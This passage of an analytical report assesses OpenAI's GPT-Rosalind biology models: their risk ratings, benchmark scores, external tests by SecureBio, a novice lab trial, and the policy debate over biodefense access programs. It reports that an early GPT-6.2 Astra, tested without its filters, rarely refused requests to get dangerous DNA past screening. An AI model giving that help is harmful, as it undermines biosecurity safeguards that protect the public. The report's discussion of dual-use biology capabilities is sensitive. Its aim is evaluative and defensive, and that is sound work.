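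The High rating was expected, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is GPT-5.5 with more training in biology. GPT-Rosalind shares the rating with OpenAI's general models. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in that family as High, including Luna, the cheapest. GPT-Rosalind differs from the general models in that it answers advanced biology questions more readily, with no filter to block a dangerous answer in real time. In June, it was less clear how far the model was from Critical.

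OpenAI also considered two dangers outside biology. It found that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It relied on its earlier rating of GPT-5.5 as below High for the risk that a model could speed up AI research, because the additional training was unrelated to that ability.

### Six tests and their scores

OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 six biology tests and compared it with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that can use roughly ten times as much computation on each answer.

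| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | Not given |
| TroubleshootingBench | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% | Not given |
| Biorisk knowledge | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% | Not given |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% | Not given |
| Protein-binding prediction | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| DNA sequence design | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |

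Most of these scores are pass rates on a single attempt. For biorisk knowledge, OpenAI had the model answer each question 32 times and graded the consensus answer. For protein binding, it counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right, so the model's single-attempt pass rate may have been lower than 3.1%.

OpenAI set a level of concern only for the protein and DNA tests. It did not state what score on the other four tests would give a model a High rating, or how well human experts do on them. Readers can compare the models, but can't work out how the scores led to the rating.

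### Fixing failed experiments

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about published laboratory procedures. Each describes a procedure with a glaring mistake and the bad result that followed, and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. The research organization FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple choice. OpenAI removed the answer options, which makes the test harder and more realistic, since researchers don't get a list of possible causes when an experiment fails.

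TroubleshootingBench tests tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly so that a model could not have memorized it. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which someone makes a realistic mistake, such as mixing a sample badly, and the experiment fails.

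GPT-Rosalind-5.5's lead over GPT-5.5 was largest on this test, at about 14 of the 156 questions. It also beat GPT-5.5 Pro, although Pro had much more computing power available. OpenAI gave no margins of error. Luck could account for several points on a test of this size, but probably not for the whole lead.

The model's largest lead on the tests of usefulness was also in laboratory procedures, so the biology training seems to have improved one skill that both sets of tests measure. OpenAI did not specifically train the model on virology or creating biological threats. But a model that gets better at explaining why experiments fail can help with many kinds of experiment, including some its developer did not intend.

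OpenAI made the biorisk knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover every stage of creating a biological threat and focus on points where a person without tacit knowledge would get stuck. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 81.1%, its highest score on any of the six tests, but the questions are multiple choice. A model that can pick the right answer from a list might not produce it without one, and an attacker would have no list.

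SecureBio supplied the virology questions, which can include images and have more than one correct answer. A model that finds one cause of a failed experiment but misses another can therefore get the question wrong. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on these questions.

### Predicting what proteins and DNA will do

The protein-binding test is closer to the expert work that the Critical threshold concerns. To design a new biological agent, whether beneficial or harmful, a scientist has to know how changing a protein would change what it does. OpenAI gave the model five very similar proteins, each designed to attach to the same spot on a target, and asked which ones did. Laboratory experiments had already shown which proteins attached. The model could use a computer and a browser, and it received predicted 3D structures of the proteins attached to the target.

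OpenAI chose proteins that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had already rated as likely to bind, so a model could not succeed by picking the protein with the best AlphaFold score. The test measures how much a language model's knowledge adds for someone who already has the best-known specialized software, which in June was almost nothing.

Exactly one protein in each set of five was a true binder, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Someone who knew it and guessed at random would have a 20% chance of being right on one attempt and a 59% chance of being right at least once in four independent attempts. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored only 3.1%, probably because it often accepted several of the proteins or none, so its score reflects poor judgment about how many designs work as well as about which ones do. The 50% level of concern makes sense only as long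 as models don't learn how many binders to expect, because random guessing would otherwise be enough to exceed it.

OpenAI chose 50% because biological projects have many steps and errors compound. A five-step project succeeds about 3% of the time if each step works half the time, and 59% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. The argument is weaker where a laboratory can test many candidates at once, as protein designers do, because a team that tests 300 designs can succeed even if most of them fail.

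In the DNA test, the model had to design sequences that certain proteins would bind to strongly. These proteins, called transcription factors, turn genes on and off, so such sequences could change how active a gene is. OpenAI used 11 transcription factors and gave the model 50 random starting sequences for each. Other software predicted how strongly the protein would bind to each design, and OpenAI compared these predictions with those for designs by Ledidi, a free program. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat Ledidi 13.6% of the time, below the 80% that OpenAI would have considered significant.

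The low scores on both tests support OpenAI's decision not to rate the model Critical, but they are also discouraging for defenders. Fourth Eon wants software that can tell a dangerous protein from a harmless one that looks almost the same, and the protein-binding test requires similar judgment. A model that fails that test could still write a useful summary for a human reviewer, but in June there was little reason to trust its own predictions.

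OpenAI's newer general models seem much better at working with proteins. In laboratory tests that OpenAI published on November 24, 35 of 322 small proteins designed by GPT-6.2 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences for these designs and chose which ones to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported a success rate of 19%, though different experiments are hard to compare.

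In a second round, the models redesigned existing antibodies and similar molecules. According to 凤凰网, 128 of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) bound to their targets, as did 179 of 272 fragments from five antibodies used as medicines. Redesigning a protein so that it still works is easier than inventing one, which helps explain why these rates are so much higher. The new results make the 3.1% score a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do by the end of the year, but they don't replace it, because designing proteins is a different task from picking the one that works out of five.

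### Three scores below GPT-5.5

OpenAI wrote in the June system card that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology troubleshooting. But in the card's scores, it trailed GPT-5.5 on three tests: virology troubleshooting by 2.5 percentage points, ProtocolQA by 0.9 and DNA design by 0.18.

The two gaps that OpenAI left out are tiny. On ProtocolQA, 0.9 points is about one question out of 108. On DNA design, the percentages correspond to 75 wins for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 76 for GPT-5.5 out of 550 attempts. OpenAI probably counted both as ties, which would be reasonable, but it should have said so. The gap on virology might also be due to chance, but readers can't tell because OpenAI did not give the number of questions in that test.

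The mistake makes the new model look slightly more capable than it was, so OpenAI was not hiding a danger. It also doesn't affect the rating, because GPT-5.5 was already rated High. Still, outsiders get most of what they know about GPT-Rosalind's risks from system cards, and few will check the text against the tables.

### New tests for GPT-Rosalind-6

For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI kept ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, biorisk knowledge and virology troubleshooting. It dropped the protein-binding and DNA tests and added four others:

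- **AAV capsid packaging prediction** concerns the protein shell of adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells.
- **SHP2 protein function prediction** concerns a human protein that helps control how cells grow.
- **The coronavirus–ACE2 cell-entry screen** concerns ACE2, the protein on human cells to which the COVID-19 virus attaches.
- **Phage–plasmid co-evolution** concerns viruses that infect bacteria and the small rings of DNA that many bacteria carry.

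Most of the new tests appear to measure how well the model can predict what a biological molecule or virus will do. The protein-binding test was meant to measure the same ability, but the new tests cover more areas of biology. The coronavirus test is the most obviously dual-use because it is about how viruses enter human cells.

The change also makes it harder to follow progress from one model to the next. The two tests on which GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was furthest below OpenAI's level of concern are gone, and readers can't tell from new tests how much of that gap GPT-Rosalind-6 has closed. The two models can be compared directly on the four remaining tests, but these mostly cover laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which matter more for the High threshold.

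GPT-Rosalind-6 is presumably at least High. It succeeds a High model, and OpenAI gives it only to organizations that have passed the stricter review for the Research tier.

### SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's general models

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before their release. All three are general models that lack GPT-Rosalind's additional biology training and have stricter safeguards, so the results apply to GPT-Rosalind only indirectly.

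GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. One of them, World-Class Bio, covers niche subjects that only a handful of specialists worldwide know well. Sol scored 68% on it, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is based on GPT-5.5, so Sol may well outscore it on such questions too.

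SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with 21.6% for experts. GPT-6 Astra had scored about three points lower. But the newer model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology and on World-Class Bio, and SecureBio concluded that it was not a distinct step forward in biological ability.

SecureBio left out questions the models refused to answer, so the scores measure the models' knowledge, not how much help an ordinary user would get. The gap between the two should be smaller for GPT-Rosalind because it refuses less often. Its customers could get more dangerous help from it than from a general model that has more knowledge but refuses to answer.

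SecureBio also had its own biologists question a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. They found that it gave even experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though it lacked judgment and still needed human input. The exercise was informal, but it is more relevant to GPT-Rosalind than a study of beginners, because most people with access to that model are trained scientists.

SecureBio's most useful finding for GPT-Rosalind came from a safeguard test of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio switched off the filters that block dangerous answers and asked the model for help getting dangerous DNA past screening. The model rarely refused, although earlier models had always refused in the same test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every time. When the filters were on, they blocked all the requests in every version.

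Without an outside test, OpenAI might not have noticed the problem before release, because the filters would have hidden it. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking, so filters can't hide a similar problem in that model. SecureBio warned that developers sometimes disable filters for trusted customers, so a model's own refusals are an important second layer of protection. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 gives no refusal rates, so outsiders can't verify OpenAI's claim that the model refuses malicious requests.

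Refusal rates can also vary widely between models. On BioTIER, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests. BioTIER would be a good test for GPT-Rosalind too, but the right score on dual-use questions would be different because vetted scientists are supposed to get answers to many of them.

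SecureBio needs OpenAI's permission to test unreleased models, and its detection team has a large grant from the OpenAI Foundation, so it is not completely independent of OpenAI. But it chose its own methods and published a finding that was embarrassing for OpenAI, which is some evidence that these ties did not soften its report.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests of models alone can't show how much people would achieve with them, so the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the results.

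In an eight-week study, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to complete harmless laboratory tasks modeled on the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. Some readers concluded that a chatbot can't make up for a beginner's lack of tacit knowledge. Others thought that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough.

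*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and chats with the models to see what had gone wrong. SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, carried out the work jointly. The paper concentrates on one task, which began with participants choosing the right materials and a method for combining them. Participants could do this planning entirely on a computer, so it should have suited an AI model well.

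Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and only 12 completed the task. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had both the right materials and the right method. The count of 56 had made it look as if nearly everyone who requested materials understood the plan and most then failed at the lab work.

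If 12 of the 29 people with a workable plan succeeded, their laboratory success rate was 41%, not 21%. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 would have completed the task if everyone had started with a workable plan. That estimate is probably too high, because people who plan carefully may also work carefully in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those without a workable plan might have failed anyway. Even so, many of the failures that at first looked like a lack of practical skill were due to bad planning, which better advice could have prevented.

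Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters for beginners because they often don't know which details to include. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find a larger benefit. Nobody can be sure without running it, because participants who get better advice early on may still get stuck on something else later.

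The trial is even less informative about GPT-Rosalind. The participants used general models from a year before GPT-Rosalind's release, which lacked its additional biology training and its connections to scientific databases. The participants were also beginners, most of whom OpenAI's vetting should keep away from GPT-Rosalind. A trained biologist in an approved laboratory who misuses their access is more worrying. Such a person already has the practical skills that the participants lacked, and would want help with harder problems.

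The trial's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's High rating. OpenAI bases the rating on whether a model could meaningfully help novices, and a trial with few successes can easily miss a modest benefit. The rating also covers models released after the trial.

### How much each kind of test can establish

OpenAI has begun to use other methods for its general models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. In one, the testing company Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiments, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further instructions. In another, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a version of the model without safeguards.

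| Kind of test | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | TroubleshootingBench | Whether a model can solve a clearly described problem | Whether a person could describe the problem and carry out the advice |
| Prediction task | Protein binding | Whether a model's judgment agrees with real experiments | Whether the ability carries over to other proteins or to a whole project |
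| Simulated laboratory work | Sequitur's test | Whether a model can manage a long series of steps | Whether it could do the same with real equipment and samples |
| Questioning by experts | The search for new threats | Whether a model readily offers dangerous ideas | Whether a more persistent user would get more out of it |
| Laboratory trial | The trial with 153 novices | Whether people do better with a model than without one | How other people would do, or the same people with a newer model |

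Question sets are inexpensive to run, and a developer can use the same one on every new model, so they are good for spotting changes such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5's improvement in troubleshooting. But the question writer has already decided which details matter. In a real laboratory, the hardest part of troubleshooting may be noticing that the sample looks slightly cloudy and realizing that this is worth mentioning.

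Prediction tasks can be scored against experimental results, so neither the developer nor an expert has to judge what a good answer looks like. They work best if the results are unpublished, because models can't have seen the answers. According to Turner, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics for a test called Bio-Probe and asked models how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Twenty-one results are too few to measure small differences between models.

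The High threshold concerns how much a model helps people, and a laboratory trial comes closest to measuring that, but trials are slow. The trial with 153 novices took eight weeks. Its results appeared more than half a year after the models it tested were released, and two months before OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind. Developers therefore have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can run a trial with it, so they rely on quicker tests.

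There is less evidence about the Critical threshold. The two experts reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at coming up with new biological threats. This is limited reassurance, because OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended requests, as an attacker without specialized knowledge would, and the definition of Critical is partly about what a model could do for an expert. Sequitur's simulation is relevant to the other part of the definition, which covers models that can complete the whole process without human help. Turner quotes OpenAI as having no indicative threshold yet for a worrying result in that test. Until OpenAI sets one, even a very good score would not show whether a model had reached Critical.

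## Policy arguments for giving defenders early access

OpenAI published its policy case for Rosalind Biodefense in its biodefense action plan on June 4, six days after the launch. The company expects AI's abilities in biology to keep spreading whatever any one company does. It therefore wants trusted partners to build strong defenses "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm."

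The argument is mostly that early access gives defenders a head start, which they would not have if attackers got equally good models on the same day. With a year's lead, defenders may have a vaccine or better DNA screening ready by the time attackers catch up.

### The action plan

The plan has five parts: giving defenders access, speeding up medical countermeasures, building early-warning systems, improving diagnostics and emergency response, and measuring the results. OpenAI commits to expanding access for qualified defenders, developing safeguards alongside new abilities, and working with institutions that can test and use the tools. It gives no budget, number of partners or date for any of this.

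OpenAI's most specific commitment is to exclude "dangerous gain-of-function research," as a 2025 U.S. executive order defines it, from the approved uses. This research makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, with potentially serious consequences for society. A national laboratory could not use the model to plan or troubleshoot such an experiment, even to learn how to stop the resulting pathogen.

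OpenAI wants governments to decide which threats matter most, set up secure places to test AI tools, pay for the testing, simplify purchasing, and support factories that can expand production in an emergency. It also wants people to judge its work by outcomes such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures, not by better models or new programs.

The case for early access holds only if the model helps defenders substantially, they can turn that help into working protection in time, and vetting keeps the added risk smaller than the benefit. For example, even if the model is useful and its users are trustworthy, a vaccine it helps design won't protect anyone unless it is manufactured.

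### How much the model helps

Others have also argued that defenders need better AI tools. Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, published an argument in 2025 that access controls and DNA screening are not enough, because AI models trained on protein sequences can design proteins that are not on any list of known threats. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former U.S. officials, wrote in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that models built for biology can predict how pathogens will evolve and sort through surveillance data faster and more cheaply than any earlier method.

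Both were writing about specialized biology models, though, while GPT-Rosalind is a language model with extra training in biology. Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, considers this difference important in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He doesn't think chatbots are the pivotal tools for designing biological medicines. According to Kaelber, about one in a thousand designed proteins worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. To get ten working proteins, a laboratory would have had to make and test about 10,000 designs in 2022 but only about 20 in 2025.

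OpenAI could reply that GPT-Rosalind helps people use the specialized tools. For example, a virologist who can't write code could ask it to set up a design program, run it and explain the output. Many of those programs are free, and a general model can also help run them, so the fair test of GPT-Rosalind is how much it adds for a laboratory that already has the programs and a general model.

The best evidence that language models can save experts a lot of time comes from an exercise that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, ran with its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how pairs of generalist biologists used the models to design laboratory protocols. Expert graders rated their designs as comparable to or better than those of specialist teams. On one task, a pair spent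 about 16 hours on work that the graders thought could otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days, or 20 to 47 times as long, assuming eight-hour days.

The graders estimated the longer time instead of measuring it, and a protocol may not work as designed. Still, even a much smaller time saving would be valuable to a team racing to develop a vaccine, and equally valuable to an attacker. Anthropic concluded that the same models could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons.

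GPT-Rosalind's head start over public models has also been short. Only a month after releasing GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored far higher in medicinal chemistry. For a defender who still uses the 5.5 model, its main advantage is probably that it answers questions the general models refuse.

### From faster research to working protection

OpenAI concedes in its plan that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, factories, clinics and public trust. This limits how much time a model can save. Suppose a vaccine takes 300 days to develop, and software can speed up the work done in 60 of them. Making that work ten times as fast would cut the total to 246 days, and no model could cut it below 240.

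Scharfman and Strahle, who warned that physical defenses grow more slowly than AI's abilities, divide those defenses into four layers: Delay, Detect, Withstand and Combat. They argue that the means of reducing the risk already exist, but that the world lacks the teams to research, prioritize and deploy them. If they are right, many projects need engineers and equipment more than free use of a model. OpenAI could answer that a good model helps most when teams are scarce, because it lets a small team do the work of a larger one. That is plausible for planning and analysis, but not for physical work such as installing air filters in thousands of schools.

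Attackers also have to do physical work. Kaelber argues that AI won't let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. He also thinks today's tools can't invent a virus from scratch, though they can help moderately skilled people alter existing ones. If laboratory work slows both sides, AI doesn't obviously favor the attacker.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think the same saving of laboratory time can be worth more to an attacker than to defenders, because pathogens copy themselves. An attacker has to succeed only once, in one laboratory, and the pathogen then spreads without further work. Defenders have to make, deliver and pay for protection for everyone who might catch it. Laboratory work is therefore a larger share of the attacker's total work.

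How much a head start would help defenders depends on what attackers are likely to make. Kaelber expects near-term threats to resemble natural pandemics, so he considers the ability to fight known viruses the cornerstone of defense. This supports OpenAI's argument, because early access is most useful for work that can start early, and defenders can develop vaccines and antibodies against known virus families before an attack. Kaelber also expects AI biology tools to deliver cures before they cause harm. But he warns that people could alter known viruses to evade existing drugs, so defenders would need countermeasures they could adapt quickly.

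In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) agrees that there is still time and, after scientists used AI to produce novel viruses in the laboratory, calls for several layers of defense before AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced. This supports starting now, but it doesn't show that giving defenders access to a model is the best first step.

Scharfman and Strahle are more worried about engineered pathogens far more dangerous than natural ones. A vaccine designed for a known virus might be useless against such a pathogen, but a good respirator would probably still work. For similar reasons, Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* favors protective equipment and germicidal light over countermeasures for particular diseases. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, so it looks for where the next donation would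 do the most good and can leave vaccines to larger funders.

OpenAI's plan includes respirators and clean-air technology but devotes a whole section to medical countermeasures. The publicly named partners work on DNA screening, proteins and vaccines. A model trained in molecular biology attracts such projects, so the program could support the work that best suits the model and neglect the protection people need most. OpenAI could correct for this by reserving some sponsorship for teams that work on masks or indoor air.

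Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a much larger program that ranges from preventing attacks to recovering from them. They want mandatory function-based DNA screening and a national wastewater monitoring system, with a trust fund to keep it running between emergencies. They would also have major hospitals maintain permanent facilities for clinical trials, and would reserve private manufacturing capacity in advance, much as the U.S. military arranges to use commercial airliners in a crisis. GPT-Rosalind might help analyze the wastewater data, but people would still have to collect the samples and arrange contracts with the hospitals.

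OpenAI largely agrees, since it asks governments for many of the same things, but governments may not provide them. The Trump administration was already seeking cuts to the health department's emergency office when OpenAI launched the program. AI access can help a well-funded public-health system work faster, but it is a poor replacement for one.

### Misuse, accidents and vetting

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that people can defeat identity checks with false identities. Kaelber cites a recent disclosure by Anthropic that five users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. OpenAI could use this case to argue for its own approach, because hiding a location from a chatbot is much easier than inventing a research institute that passes a business check.

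Vetting is less effective against insiders. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the U.S. Army's main biodefense laboratory, had sent them. His employer would have been an obvious candidate for a program like Rosalind Biodefense.

It does even less to prevent accidents. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) warns that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability and that AI-enabled biological research is expanding. In 2014, safety failures at the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention exposed dozens of employees to live anthrax, and the agency mistakenly sent another laboratory a sample contaminated with H5N1 bird flu. These accidents didn't require bad intentions, and the agency would presumably pass any check of its identity and purpose.

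If GPT-Rosalind helps laboratories plan experiments faster, they may do more experiments with dangerous pathogens. Accidents could then become more frequent even if each experiment were as safe as before. OpenAI's ban on dangerous gain-of-function research removes some of the riskiest work, but ordinary vaccine research can also require live viruses. However, a model that spots mistakes in a protocol might prevent some accidents. OpenAI could reduce the risk further by asking applicants for their laboratories' safety records.

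The risk also depends on how many people have access. If GPT-Rosalind had 5,000 approved users and one in 100,000 tried to misuse it each year, there would be one attempt every 20 years on average. With 20,000 users, there would be one every five years. The benefits would probably grow more slowly than the number of users if OpenAI admitted the most capable defenders first. Giving access to a dozen leading laboratories might therefore be clearly worthwhile, while the added risk of admitting a thousandth applicant might outweigh the added benefit.

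OpenAI already gives GPT-Rosalind to large drug companies, so giving it to a screening company with a few employees adds little to the total risk, which partly supports the program. But the benefits of biodefense can't justify the risk from all the other customers. Those customers' own work, such as developing new medicines, has to justify their access.

OpenAI could also argue that keeping GPT-Rosalind from defenders would not stop attackers from using other tools. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review of about 370 biology models, which found that fewer than 3% of the accompanying publications documented any safeguards. Anyone can download some of the most capable of these models.

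This reply works better for protein design than for laboratory work, because a downloaded design model can propose a protein but can't explain why an experiment failed. GPT-Rosalind-5.5's largest improvement over GPT-5.5 was in this kind of troubleshooting, so its help there is harder to replace and vetting matters most for that ability.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also discuss Rosalind Biodefense itself in a single paragraph. They would judge it by whether trusted laboratories produce new countermeasures faster and whether the restrictions prevent harmful use, but they don't assess whether it has met either criterion.

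Shankar Sundaram, the Lawrence Livermore director whom OpenAI quoted when it launched the program, is a contributing author of the report. He also advised the Belfer project and wrote its proposal for a national center for biological data. The report's paragraph on Rosalind is cautious, so there is no sign that he influenced it in OpenAI's favor, but the report is not completely independent of the program's partners.

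### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government has chosen to build an institution of its own. On October 24, it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and develop countermeasures faster. It described the lab as backed by up to £300 million. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists the contributions:

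| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in credits for computing power and model use, plus trusted access to its strongest models for the lab's work |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly trusted access to Gemini and specialized science models |
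| Basecamp Research | Access to its biology models and technical expertise |

OpenAI is taking part through Rosalind Biodefense, and its commitment is the largest publicly connected with the program. It also goes beyond the original offer. In May, OpenAI promised developers GPT-Rosalind, but it has promised the lab the "most capable relevant models", which could also include general models. The Cabinet Office's wording doesn't make clear whether the £100 million in credits is part of the program or only the trusted access is.

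The £300 million is less than it sounds. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies are contributing credits and model access, not cash. The lab can't use credits to pay salaries, such as a virologist's. The companies also set their own prices, so £100 million in credits may cost a company much less than £100 million to provide.

OpenAI's share is worth about $134 million. If checking a DNA order with GPT-Rosalind costs about 20 cents, this share would pay for about 670 million checks. Agents that work on a problem for days would use up the credits much faster, but the lab is still likely to run short of scientists and laboratory space before it runs short of credits.

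The British government is also paying for some of the other work. According to 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), the AI biosecurity lab is part of a package of about £600 million, which includes £65 million to develop countermeasures against pathogens. The lab will work with the public health, animal health and defense research agencies, and with the regulator that approves medicines. Those connections could matter as much as the models, because even an excellent warning system protects people only if a health agency trusts the warning and acts on it.

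The arrangement also makes the lab less dependent on one company. If OpenAI withdrew or raised its prices, the lab could continue with Anthropic's models. A developer in Rosalind Biodefense whose tool works only with GPT-Rosalind would not have that option.

OpenAI still decides who can use its models. The Cabinet Office still describes the access for the British government's new lab as "trusted", and it doesn't explain whether OpenAI will vet the lab's staff and partners or accept the government's judgment. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the government funds the UK AI Security Institute, which tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, and now wants generous help from both companies for the lab.

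### Who should choose the defenders

Few of these critics would oppose giving defenders advanced AI. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want it for American biodefense, and the British government is building a lab centered on it. But someone can support giving GPT-Rosalind to Lawrence Livermore without agreeing that OpenAI should decide whether a public laboratory in Uganda gets it.

The best argument for letting OpenAI choose which defenders get early access is speed. If it had waited for the government to choose them, they might still not have access. When OpenAI opened the program in May, the U.S. government had no access program of its own for such models. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that it created only a voluntary review for cybersecurity and left out biology.

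One objection is that OpenAI has a commercial interest in deciding who gets access. Another is that choosing between projects requires judgments beyond security, such as whether an Ebola vaccine matters more than a flu forecast, or whether a poor country's laboratory should come before a rich one's. OpenAI has no special authority to make those choices, and a public-health agency that it rejects can't appeal to an elected official.

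Governments can also be bad at choosing who should get early access. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons while expanding its own weapons program. Scharfman and Strahle recount that the program employed tens of thousands of scientists and that the Soviets also stockpiled vaccines for their own population. If every government could certify its own laboratories as defensive, the Soviet laboratories would have qualified. Even an honest government will tend to put its own citizens first.

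Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that AI companies run a shared access program, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry group. An applicant that one company rejected as dangerous could then not turn to another. But a mistaken rejection would shut an honest laboratory out of every leading model, so the program would need a proper appeals process.

A public body could instead check researchers once on behalf of all the companies. The U.S. National Institutes of Health already has committees that approve access to sensitive genetic data, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a standard credential for researchers who use higher-risk biological data. The government could extend that credential to AI models. A small laboratory would then fill out one application instead of several, and each company could still monitor its own model and suspend suspicious accounts.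 This would take time, because the public body would need funding and staff who understand both biology and AI.

OpenAI could make a smaller change now by separating the decision about which proposals are most useful from the decision about which applicants pose a security risk. An outside committee of public-health experts could rank the proposals by how much they would help, and OpenAI could keep the power to reject an applicant on security grounds. If the committee ranked a wastewater project in Uganda above a protein project at a wealthy American laboratory, OpenAI would have to sponsor the Ugandan project or give a security reason for refusing.
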